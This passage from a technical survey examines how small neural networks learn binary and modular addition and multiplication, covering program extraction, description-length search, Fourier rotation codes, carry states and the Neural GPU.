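for x, y in bit_pairs:        # lowest bits first
    digit, carry = x ^ y ^ carry, x + y + carry > 1
    output(digit)
```

The symbol `^` stands for exclusive or, so the new digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 3, the program starts from the lowest bit and reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). It writes 0 with a carry of 1, then 1 with a carry of 1, then 1 with no carry. The result is 110 in binary, which is 6. Electronic engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder.

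Neither formula uses the previous digit, so two clusters with the same carry lead to the same results from then on. The program is more informative than a probe that decodes the carry, because it specifies how the carry changes and what it affects. Choosing the shortest program does influence how the clusters are labelled. If MIPS had swapped 0 and 1 in the carry labels, the program would have been just as correct but probably longer. The number of states doesn't depend on this choice, because the clusters are so distinct.

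Michaud and colleagues then translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and added statements of what the program should do. They write that this proves the program correct for any binary numbers, but the code in their appendix covers only ten-bit numbers and discards a carry out of the tenth bit.

Induction over the columns extends the result to every length. Let $S$ be the sum of the two input bits and the incoming carry, so $S$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program writes 1 if $S$ is odd and 0 otherwise, which is the remainder when $S$ is divided by 2. It carries 1 if $S$ is 2 or 3 and 0 otherwise, which is the quotient. So if the incoming carry is correct, the digit and the outgoing carry are too. The first carry is correctly 0, so every column is correct.

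All of this concerns the program rather than the network. The network matches the program on the sums that Michaud and colleagues tested, but they didn't prove that its hidden state stays near the four clusters on inputs of any length. The tests were fairly demanding for ten-bit sums, because a batch of 65,536 random pairs contains on average about 32 in which a carry starts in the lowest column and passes through all the others. One could also test whether small deviations from the clusters shrink, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did for their base 4 network.

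### Why most of the other adders failed

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. The benchmark included only tasks on which a network had been trained to full accuracy, so in the other 30 the network learned the task but MIPS failed to recover a program. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which Michaud and colleagues used for comparison in January 2024, solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples, but not 13 of those that MIPS solved.

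The success rate depended heavily on the kind of formula. In the journal version of their paper, Michaud and colleagues list which kind each task called for, and counting the entries gives these totals:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean, for bits | 15 | 10 |
| General formula for integers | 27 | 5 |
| MIPS not expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Binary addition belongs to the Boolean group. Addition in bases 3 to 7 belongs to the group that needs a general formula, and MIPS solved none of these five tasks. The networks themselves were small and accurate:

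| Base | Hidden units | Width of the inner layer | Test loss | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.0000000025 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.0000023 | No |

Each network outputs its digit as a single number, and the test loss measures how far that number is from the correct one. Even in base 7, the typical error is only about 0.002. The appendix lists the inner layer as part of the output network $g$, but it probably belongs to the update network $f$. Without an inner layer, $f$ would be linear and couldn't turn the column totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 into the carries 0, 0, 1 and 1.

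The wider layers don't mean that addition itself gets harder in higher bases. The inner layer uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them are enough in any base $B$. If $T$ is the column total, they can compute

$$r_1 = T, \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\, T - B + 1), \qquad r_3 = \max(0,\, T - B)$$

The carry is then $r_2 - r_3$, and the digit is $r_1 - B(r_2 - r_3)$. In base 7, 5 + 6 gives $T = 11$, so $r_2 = 5$ and $r_3 = 4$, which correctly gives a carry of 1 and a digit of 4. The increase from 4 units to 10 more likely reflects how often training found a solution in five attempts.

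In one of the two main kinds of failure that Michaud and colleagues describe for MIPS, the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity distorts it enough that a few entries in the table receive the wrong integer. A person could guess the intended formula from such a table, but MIPS requires an exact fit and finds none. This happened with the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. Training on a smaller range of numbers might help.

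In other cases, a network stores information as a continuous quantity, so there are no separate states to find. Michaud and colleagues give this explanation for the tasks of finding which number has occurred most often so far. They suggest that MIPS could handle such networks if it allowed variables with fractional values.

They don't say which problem affected addition in bases 3 to 7, and they show no hidden states for those networks. An adder could in principle have the second problem if it kept a fraction that depends on all the earlier columns and compared it with a threshold to get the carry. Its states would then spread out instead of gathering in $2B$ clusters, one for each combination of digit and carry. A plot of the hidden states would probably show which problem occurred.

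The limit on formula length may also have contributed. MIPS writes formulas with each operation after its arguments, and counts every variable, constant and operation as one symbol. In base 3, the natural formula for the digit is $(x + y + c) \bmod 3$, which becomes `x y + c + 3 %`. That takes seven symbols, one over the limit, so MIPS would have missed it even with a perfect lattice. Binary addition avoided the problem because the Boolean method has no such limit. But the limit can't explain every failure in the group, because MIPS also failed at adding numbers modulo 4, which takes only five symbols.

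Michaud and colleagues say that many of the unsuccessful tasks failed only narrowly, and they expect better training and a better lattice search to solve some of them. If the formula limit was the main obstacle for addition, a slightly longer search might be enough. If the networks use fractions, MIPS would need a different way to represent their states.

### A network small enough to prove correct

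MIPS searches for a small network and simplifies it after training. Lan and colleagues made simplicity part of the quantity that training minimises. They followed the minimum description length principle, which chooses the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. For a network $G$ and training data $D$, they minimise

$$|G| + |D : G|$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the network. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the correct answers given the network's predictions. A binary digit takes one bit to specify if the network gives it a probability of 1/2, and none if the network correctly predicts it with certainty. An extra unit or connection therefore reduces the total only if it saves more bits on the answers than it adds to the network.

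The code for the network has to assign a number of bits to every part. A linear activation function adds no bits, and squaring adds two. Rounding down, ReLU and the sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) add four each, and a step function adds eight. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator, so simple fractions take fewer bits. By their formula, a weight of 1/2 takes 7 bits, while 0.4871, or 4871/10,000, takes 57, but ordinary training doesn't favor the simpler fraction.

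Gradient descent can't minimise this quantity, because adding a unit or changing a denominator is a discrete change. Lan and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search over a population of 125,000 networks, divided into 250 groups. At each step, the search picks two networks from a group, discards the one with the longer description and replaces it with a modified copy of the other. A modification can add or remove a unit or a connection, change a weight, or switch an activation function. Occasionally, a few networks move to another group. A run of 25,000 generations creates about three billion networks.

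For addition, they trained on all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, with the two bits of each column as input. The winning network has only three units besides the inputs. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two bits, the units compute

$$s_t = a_t + b_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \left\lfloor \frac{s_t}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad y_t = s_t - 2c_t$$

The first unit adds the column and the incoming carry. The second halves this total and rounds it down, which gives the next carry. The third subtracts twice the new carry from the total, and what remains is the output bit. For 7 + 5, the steps are as follows:

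| Column | Bits | Incoming carry | Total | Next carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output bits worth 4 and 8 are 1, so the result is 12.

These are the formulas for column addition in base 2 instead of base 10, and a short proof shows that they work for all numbers. At the first step, the recurrent connection supplies 0, which is the correct carry. If the carry into a column is correct, the first unit holds the correct total for that column. Halving the totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 and rounding down gives the carries 0, 0, 1 and 1, and subtracting twice the carry from each total leaves the digits 0, 1, 0 and 1. So the digit and the next carry are also correct, and the same reasoning applies to every later column.

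This proof covers the network itself, whereas the Dafny proof covers a program extracted from one. The network's weights are exactly 1/2, 1 and −2, and rounding down always gives a whole number, so no small errors arise that could build up over a long sum. The proof therefore doesn't need to show that the hidden states return to their clusters. Lan and colleagues knew of no earlier recurrent network proven to keep a carry over any number of digits.

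Lan and colleagues point out that the design can also add three or more numbers, with more inputs connected to the first unit. The carry can then exceed 1, but the same weights still handle it correctly. With 1/10 and 10 in place of 1/2 and 2, the three units would compute decimal sums. The output would then need a different interpretation, because Lan and colleagues treat it as the probability of a 1.

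### What simplicity adds and what it costs

The clearest benefit of a size penalty is that a network can learn the general rule from very few examples. The description-length search found perfect adders from 400 training pairs and from only 100. Lan and colleagues tested them on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers and compared them with 84 configurations of ordinary networks, including Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 2 to 128 hidden units. The best of the ordinary networks reached 74.9% accuracy after training on 100 pairs and 79.4% after 400.

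Those figures don't show that gradient descent can't find an exact adder. The binary network that Michaud and colleagues analysed was trained by gradient descent and had only two hidden units. But it was trained for far longer, with at least 10,000 steps of 4,096 examples each, or about 41 million examples. The ordinary networks in the other study were trained on the same 400 short sums a thousand times. Those sums probably weren't varied enough to rule out methods that work only for small numbers.

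The advantage could also have come from the evolutionary search or the unusual activation functions, so Lan and colleagues kept both the same and changed only the quantity that the search minimised. They ran this comparison on a different task, predicting strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. The last column gives the average bits per symbol on new strings, and the best possible value is 0.258.

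| Quantity minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Test error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Prediction error alone | 126 | 299 | Infinite |
| Error and absolute size of weights (L1) | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Error and squared size of weights (L2) | 6 | 33 | Infinite |
| Error and network size in bits | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

An infinite error means the network assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. The size penalty was therefore responsible for the better result on this task, and penalties on the weights were a poor substitute. A similar result seems likely for addition, but Lan and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison there.

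However, the search becomes unreliable as tasks require larger networks. To recognise correctly nested brackets of two kinds, a network has to remember the order of all open brackets. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand, with 23 units, and its total description, including the data, took 147,804 bits. The search, with twice as many networks as before, found only a network that took 148,497 bits and still made some errors. The description-length measure thus ranked the correct network higher, but the search did not find it. This may be because a half-built memory is no better than none, so the small changes that lead towards a complete one bring no improvement. Lan and colleagues also left out general multiplication, because their format would have written each number as a row of repeated symbols, and the products would quickly have become too long.

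A unit that rounds down supplies most of the carry formula and adds four bits to the network's description length. A tanh or ReLU network has to build a threshold from smooth or sloping functions, which may be why it is so much harder to read. The description-length adder shows that a network can express the carry in one simple unit, but networks without that unit may work differently.

Preferring small networks also affects which algorithm one finds. An adder that stores the last digit sum that settled the carry needs more distinct values than one that stores the carry itself, so a search that penalizes every part would tend to discard it. MIPS has a similar bias because it analyses the simplest network that passes the test. A two-valued carry found by either method is good evidence about that network but weaker evidence about larger ones, which have room for less compact solutions. Adding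 noise during training, as in the base 4 adder, is a milder way to encourage distinct states. This method still uses gradient descent and standard tanh units, but it doesn't produce weights simple enough for a proof of a few lines.

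## Digits as rotations in networks that add modulo a number

Each digit that a decimal column adder writes is the column total modulo 10. The most detailed account of how a recurrent network computes such a remainder comes from a network that adds modulo 113. It represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation. Each of its two inputs is a single symbol for a whole number from 0 to 112, so it has no columns or carries. Its method might explain how a network computes the digit within one column, but it doesn't explain multi-digit addition as a whole.

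### Adding by turning

Take a circle of radius 1 and place the number $a$ at the point

$$(\cos \omega a,\ \sin \omega a), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. Each step from one number to the next turns the point by the angle $\omega$. After $p$ steps the point has gone round exactly $k$ times and is back where it started, so numbers with the same remainder share a point. Adding $b$ means turning by a further $\omega b$, and the angle-sum identities give the new point:

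$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b$$

To find the answer, the network gives each candidate $q$ a score:

$$\cos\omega(a+b-q) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega q + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega q$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $q$ is the correct remainder. For each candidate $q$, $\cos\omega q$ and $\sin\omega q$ are constants, so the output layer can store them as weights.

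For 7 + 8 modulo 10 with $k = 1$, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.309, −0.951), and the angle-addition identities combine these into (−1, 0). That point is at 180°, which represents 5.

With $k = 1$, the candidates 4 and 6 score almost as well as 5. Adding the scores from several frequencies can separate them better, even when none of those frequencies is enough alone. For example, with $k = 5$, a digit's point depends only on whether the digit is odd or even, and with $k = 2$ only on its remainder after division by 5. Each combination of parity and remainder belongs to exactly one digit (a case of the Chinese remainder theorem).

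| Candidate for 7 + 8 | Score with $k = 1$ | Summed score with $k = 2$ and $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | −1.81 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The identities multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, whereas an ordinary unit only adds its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows that squaring is enough. If a unit squares $\cos(\omega a + \phi) + \cos(\omega b + \psi)$, the result contains

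$$2\cos(\omega a + \phi)\cos(\omega b + \psi) = \cos(\omega(a+b) + \phi + \psi) + \cos(\omega(a-b) + \phi - \psi)$$

Only the term with $a+b$ is useful. The other terms average out when many units have random phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ and the output weights are matched to $\phi + \psi$. A tanh unit can approximate this because its curve bends everywhere except at 0, so its response to small changes around a nonzero input includes a squared term.

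### A recurrent network that adds modulo 113

Rangamani (2025) looked for this method in a simple recurrent network with 256 tanh units (*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*). The network read $a$, then $b$, then an equals sign, and was trained to output the sum modulo 113. It trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 4,000 passes its loss on the remaining pairs had fallen to zero.

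Rangamani applied a Fourier transform to the weights and hidden states to measure how strongly each frequency contributes to them. Of the 56 possible frequencies, six contained most of the signal: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The same six appeared in the vectors for the input numbers and in the output layer, although training could set the two independently.

He then split each weight matrix into components ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition) and counted how many the network needed for full accuracy. The embedding, which turns input numbers into vectors, needed 12, as did the input weights and the output layer. Six frequencies require 12 components, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The recurrent matrix needed 32.

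The best evidence for rotation comes from the last hidden state. For each frequency, Rangamani took the part of the state that the output layer reads and fitted it with a combination of $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$. The relative errors ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%, so this part of the state depends almost entirely on the sum, whichever two numbers produced it. Correct answers alone would not show this, because a network can give the right answer the highest score even if its scores vary between pairs with the same sum.

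Finally, he removed frequencies from the output layer, first one at a time and then cumulatively:

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this frequency | Accuracy without this and all frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The final figure is the accuracy of guessing, 1 in 113. Removing only one frequency at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered, because even the most harmful single removal lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Ablating single components can mislead in this way whenever several components supply the same answer, as they did in the subtraction and addition Transformers that Quirke and colleagues studied.

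The network can lose a frequency because the correct answer normally outscores the others by a wide margin. If all six frequencies count equally, it scores 6 and the best wrong candidate only about 2.9. Since 113 is prime, any single frequency also gives the correct answer the highest score, but the closest wrong candidate scores 99.85% as much. The correct answer should therefore still have won narrowly when only frequency 20 was left. However, a neighbouring candidate wins if its output weights are just 0.2% larger, which probably accounts for the 6.2%.

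The cumulative test removes the frequencies in only one order. There are twenty possible sets of three frequencies to remove, so the 87.3% may not be typical. Removing all six also removes everything the output layer uses, so accuracy would fall to chance whatever the earlier steps had computed. Rangamani doesn't report a control that removes random directions within the same space.

There seems to be nothing special about these six frequencies. Other training runs settled on six to eight. In two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random initial weights. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a bound that suggests why about six are enough. If $m$ frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer leads every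 other candidate by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $p = 113$, a probability of 90% and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six random frequencies would be enough. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this growth in feed-forward networks and Transformers, but they did not test recurrent networks.

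### What the recurrent weights do

Rangamani's analysis describes the inputs and the final state well, but not the calculation between them, although he writes that it gives a complete description of how the network solves the task. Each pair of components in the output layer corresponds to one frequency, but he found no such match in the embedding, the input weights or the recurrent matrix. The strongest component of the embedding, for example, mixes frequencies 47 and 29. Removing one frequency's components from these layers also weakened other frequencies.

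This mixing may come partly from the method of analysis. A singular value decomposition orders directions by strength, and if two frequencies are about equally strong, it can return mixtures of them even when the network processes them separately. Rewriting the recurrent matrix in terms of cosines and sines would avoid the problem. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the rewritten matrix to be simple. It constructs a recurrent network with squaring units that adds a sequence of numbers one at a time, without needing more units for longer sequences. The network's recurrent matrix combines only units of the same frequency, so it splits into separate blocks when the units are reordered.

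Marchetti and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, and the recurrent matrix became approximately block-shaped. They call this partial evidence because they prove that such a solution exists but not that training finds it. Their units also multiply inputs far more easily than tanh units do. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't generally make even the unit in a single-unit network specialise in one frequency.

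The number of components in the recurrent matrix, 32 instead of 12, is also unexplained. The network applies this matrix twice, first to bring $a$ to the step where $b$ arrives and then to bring the combined state to the equals sign. The combined state probably contains $a$ and $b$ separately as well as their products, which would require more directions than the sum alone.

Researchers disagree about this intermediate stage in Transformers and feed-forward networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two algorithms that use numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates, following the angle-sum identities. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points to get a point inside the circle, then uses only absolute values. For 7 and 8, the average lies at 270°, halfway between 252° and 288°. Doubling this angle gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, as before.

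Averaging works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because they cancel. Modulo 10, digits that differ by 5, such as 7 and 2, cancel at every odd frequency. They do not cancel at even frequencies, but those frequencies determine the sum only modulo 5. A network that computes decimal digits by averaging would therefore need another way to handle these pairs. With a prime modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite.

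Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks use the Clock at all. They examined the inputs to the first layer of units, before the activation function, in the published Transformer that had served as an example of the Clock. For each frequency, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected if the network averages. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

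Their experiments don't include recurrent networks, but the equation of the simple recurrent network shows where such a network could compute the products in the angle-sum identities. When $b$ arrives, each unit receives one term that depends on $b$ and one that depends on the previous state, and therefore on $a$. The network only adds these terms before it applies the tanh function, so the products can only come from tanh, either in this step or at the equals sign. The accurate fit to $\cos\omega(a+b)$ in the last state shows that the network ends with a rotated point, but it doesn't show that the network got there by the multiplication that the identities describe.

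A strong frequency in a network's weights is weaker evidence still. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM and a Transformer of about 300 million parameters each on the same ten billion tokens of text, then examined their vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. Both sets of vectors had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. But linear probes for a number's last digit scored 85 on the Transformer's vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and no better than chance on the LSTM's.

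The peak at period 10 measures how far apart the average vectors for different last digits are, but a probe also needs numbers with the same last digit to lie close together. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a code that adds $A$ times the last digit to $B$ times the number formed by the other digits. For 247, that is $7A + 24B$. The first term produces the peak whatever $B$ is, but if $B$ is large, numbers ending in 7 overlap with numbers ending in every other digit. Adding residual connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged, let the LSTM learn separable classes. Rangamani's claim rests on fitting the final state and removing frequencies, as well as on peaks.

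### When to expect a circle and when separate states

Training on multi-digit sums can favour periodic codes. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers on sums with up to nine digits per number, treating three digits as one symbol. Each output symbol was a sum modulo 1000, plus a possible carry, and probes predicted remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and every sum fitted into one symbol, so that nothing wrapped around, the codes varied with the random seed and the training method, and the probes performed near chance. Bai and colleagues found Fourier codes for digits in a Transformer that multiplies.

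Probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 when the network was trained in base 15, but failed when it was trained in base 16. Fu and colleagues explain that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller coprime factors, so the task doesn't split into smaller independent ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because rotation with $k = 1$ works for any base.

Recurrent networks trained on the same task can learn either rotation or separate states. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) trained 90 networks of 100 tanh or ReLU units to judge whether three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, sum to a multiple of 3. Some networks oscillated, and each input shifted the oscillation by a nearly constant amount, so that its phase encoded the sum modulo 3. Others settled at fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line, and each input moved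 them from one point to another. The paper calls rotation a "natural but not inevitable" outcome. However, the task is so small that a network can count along a line without wrapping around, because the three numbers sum to at most 6.

Longer sequences favour separate states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks to report after every bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd, which is addition modulo 2. One network, trained on all sequences of up to ten bits, at first gave each sequence its own hidden state. Later in training, states merged if they required the same outputs for every continuation of the sequence, until only a finite number remained. The network then worked on every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

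In their theory, states merge because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state, so moving one state towards another that already gives the right answer reduces the error. Merging requires enough training data and small initial weights, and in the experiments networks switched abruptly from memorising to generalising as these conditions improved. States for short sequences often failed to merge, leaving more than the two states the task needs. The same effect might have contributed to the redundant clusters in the base 4 adder, although that network also had noise and a weight penalty.

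Merging and rotation are compatible. If a network assigns all pairs with the same sum modulo 113 to one point, it has 113 states, and these can lie on a circle. Turning a point preserves any error in its angle, so errors accumulate over a long sequence unless something pulls the state back. If each addition modulo 10 introduced an independent error of about 1°, the total would typically reach 18°, halfway to the next digit, after about 320 additions. Rangamani's network adds only once, so it needs little correction. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches in a Transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly (*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, 2025). It does arithmetic modulo 23 within each pass, and they force its internal states into discrete codes between passes to prevent drift.

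A rotation can't update the carry, because it never brings two different points together. Adding a digit modulo 10 is reversible, since subtracting the digit undoes it. But adding the digits 8 and 6 sets the carry to 1 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two different states become the same. Marchetti and colleagues also distinguish reversible operations from resets, and their theory covers only reversible operations.

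A digit's position on the circle also doesn't show whether a column produced a carry. For example, 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 both end at 180°, but only 7 + 8 produces a carry. The network can easily include an incoming carry as an extra turn of 36°, but it has to get the outgoing carry from another quantity, such as the size of the total. We would therefore expect a digit-serial adder to represent the carry with separate, stable states. The digit could be on a circle without accumulating errors because the network needs it for only one step.

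The adders examined so far use bases too small to test this. In base 4, the four digits on a circle form a square, and two units that switch between −1 and 1 produce the same four corners. In base 10, a rotation code would arrange the digits in an evenly spaced ring for at least one frequency, while arbitrary clusters need not form one. One could then rotate the state by 36° in that plane just before the output and check whether every digit increases by one, with 9 becoming 0.

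## Multi-digit multiplication

Each digit of a product is a column total modulo 10, so a network could compute it by rotation, as it could a digit of a sum. The main difference from addition is that the network has to remember more. An adder can discard two digits as soon as it has added them, but a network that multiplies has to retain the digits it has read, because it must multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, including digits it has not yet read.

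### How many states a multiplier needs

Suppose that a network reads two numbers digit-serially and writes one digit of the product per step. After $k$ steps, it has read the lowest $k$ digits of each number, which form the numbers $A$ and $B$. If the digits still to come form $A'$ and $B'$, the full product is

$$(A + 10^k A')(B + 10^k B') = AB + 10^k(AB' + A'B) + 10^{2k}A'B'$$

The network has already written the lowest $k$ digits of this product, which are the lowest $k$ digits of $AB$. What remains to be written is the number

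$$Q + AB' + A'B + 10^k A'B', \qquad Q = \left\lfloor \frac{AB}{10^k} \right\rfloor$$

Future output therefore depends on $A$, $B$ and the quotient $Q$. In 47 × 86, the network has written 42 after two steps, and $Q = 40$. If no more digits follow, it must write 40 to complete the product 4042. If the next digits are 1 and 0, the problem becomes 147 × 86 = 12,642, and the rest of the answer is 126, or $Q + B$. If they are 0 and 1, the problem becomes 47 × 186 = 8742, and the rest is 87, or $Q + A$.

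No two pairs of numbers can share a state, because two pairs that gave the same output for all three of these continuations would have the same $Q$, $B$ and $A$. There are $10^{2k}$ pairs, so an exact machine needs that many states after $k$ steps: 100 after one step, 10,000 after two and a million after three. An adder needs only two carry states at any length.

The carry contributes little to this growth. When both numbers have $n$ digits, a column contains at most $n$ partial products, each at most 81. If the incoming carry is at most $9n$, the column total is at most $81n + 9n = 90n$, so the next carry is also at most $9n$. The first carry is 0, so the bound holds in every column. Numbers made up of 9s almost reach it. For example, 9999 × 9999 produces a carry of 35, and the bound is 36.

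A million states amount to only about 20 bits of memory, but a full transition table for them would have 100 million entries, one for each combination of a state and a pair of input digits. If the network stores the six digits separately, a few lines are enough to describe where it keeps each digit and how it combines them.

Memory still limits the length of the numbers. A network with 64 units, each a 32-bit number, has 2048 bits of hidden state. Two $k$-digit numbers take about $6.64k$ bits, so this network could hold at most about 308 digits of each, even if it used every bit.

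### Two procedures to look for

The state count does not determine the procedure. A network could store the digits and compute each column sum when it reaches that column, as in the schoolbook method. It could also multiply each new digit by everything it has stored as soon as the digit arrives. If the next digits are $a$ and $b$, this second method computes

$$T = Q + aB + bA + 10^k ab$$

It writes $T \bmod 10$ and keeps $\lfloor T/10 \rfloor$ as the new quotient. After the ones column of 47 × 86, it has $A = 7$, $B = 6$ and $Q = 4$. The digits 4 and 8 then give $T = 4 + 24 + 56 + 320 = 404$, so it writes 4 and keeps 40. The column method keeps a carry of 8 at this point, because it has not yet multiplied 4 by 8.

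A probe might not distinguish the two methods. $A$ and $B$ determine both the carry and the quotient, so one can in principle compute either from the hidden state of any exact multiplier. An intervention would be more informative. After two columns of 47 × 86, one could change the stored tens digit of 47 from 4 to 5 and leave everything else unchanged. The column method would then compute 5 × 8 + 8 = 48 in the hundreds column and give 4842. The other method would still give 4042, because it has already added the product of 4 and 8.

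### The Neural GPU

Multiplication by columns also needs more calculation per step as the numbers grow. When multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, the middle column contains 1,000 partial products, but an ordinary recurrent network does the same amount of calculation at every step. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, avoided both limits with a network whose memory and number of steps grow with the input.

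Their Neural GPU writes the whole problem into its state before the first update. The state is a grid four cells wide, with one row for each input symbol and 24 numbers in each cell. At every step, the network updates each cell from that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere and gates like those of a GRU. It performs as many steps as the input has symbols, then reads the answer from the first column of the grid. Like an ordinary recurrent network, it repeats one update, but its state grows with the input and it receives no new digits between steps.

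In principle, local updates are enough for multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever point out that a cellular automaton can multiply two $n$-bit numbers in time proportional to $n$ using Atrubin's algorithm. They trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, written one after the other, and counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right.

| Task | Neural GPU | Stack-augmented network | LSTM with attention |
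|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2000 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |

The LSTM had three layers of 64 units and about 200,000 weights, against the Neural GPU's 30,000, yet it did not even fit the multiplication problems it was trained on. The result comes from one design and one training method, so it does not prove that LSTMs cannot learn 20-bit multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever credit a related network, the Grid LSTM, with multiplying 15-digit decimal numbers, but *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* describes its 15-digit result as addition.

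The Neural GPU was also hard to train. The results in the table are the best of 729 runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few worked at 2000 bits. Training began with six separate sets of weights, which the network used in turn, and a growing penalty gradually forced the sets to become equal. Without this technique, the network had trouble fitting even the training problems. Multiplication needed more data than addition. With only 2000 training examples, some networks learned to add 200-bit numbers, but none learned to multiply well.

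Kaiser and Sutskever did not manage to train a network on long decimal multiplication. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* succeeded by starting with smaller bases and enlarging the cells:

| Bases used in training | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
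| 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) describes a Neural GPU that learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000. All the trained models had less than 1% error on inputs a hundred times longer than those in training. The network also learned decimal multiplication, with each decimal digit written in binary.

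### Products that expose a wrong carry

A model with a low error rate on random numbers can still fail often on other inputs. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* examined a decimal multiplier with less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It could compute 2 × 2, but it failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Some wrong answers to such problems had a block of about fifteen stray digits where there should have been zeros. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded in this way.

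Random tests would almost never reveal this problem, because only one random number in ten billion starts with ten zeros. The failure also suggests that the network does not apply the column method correctly at every position. If it did, padding would cause no trouble, because zeros add nothing to a column sum. Models trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, and averaging several models removed the problem.

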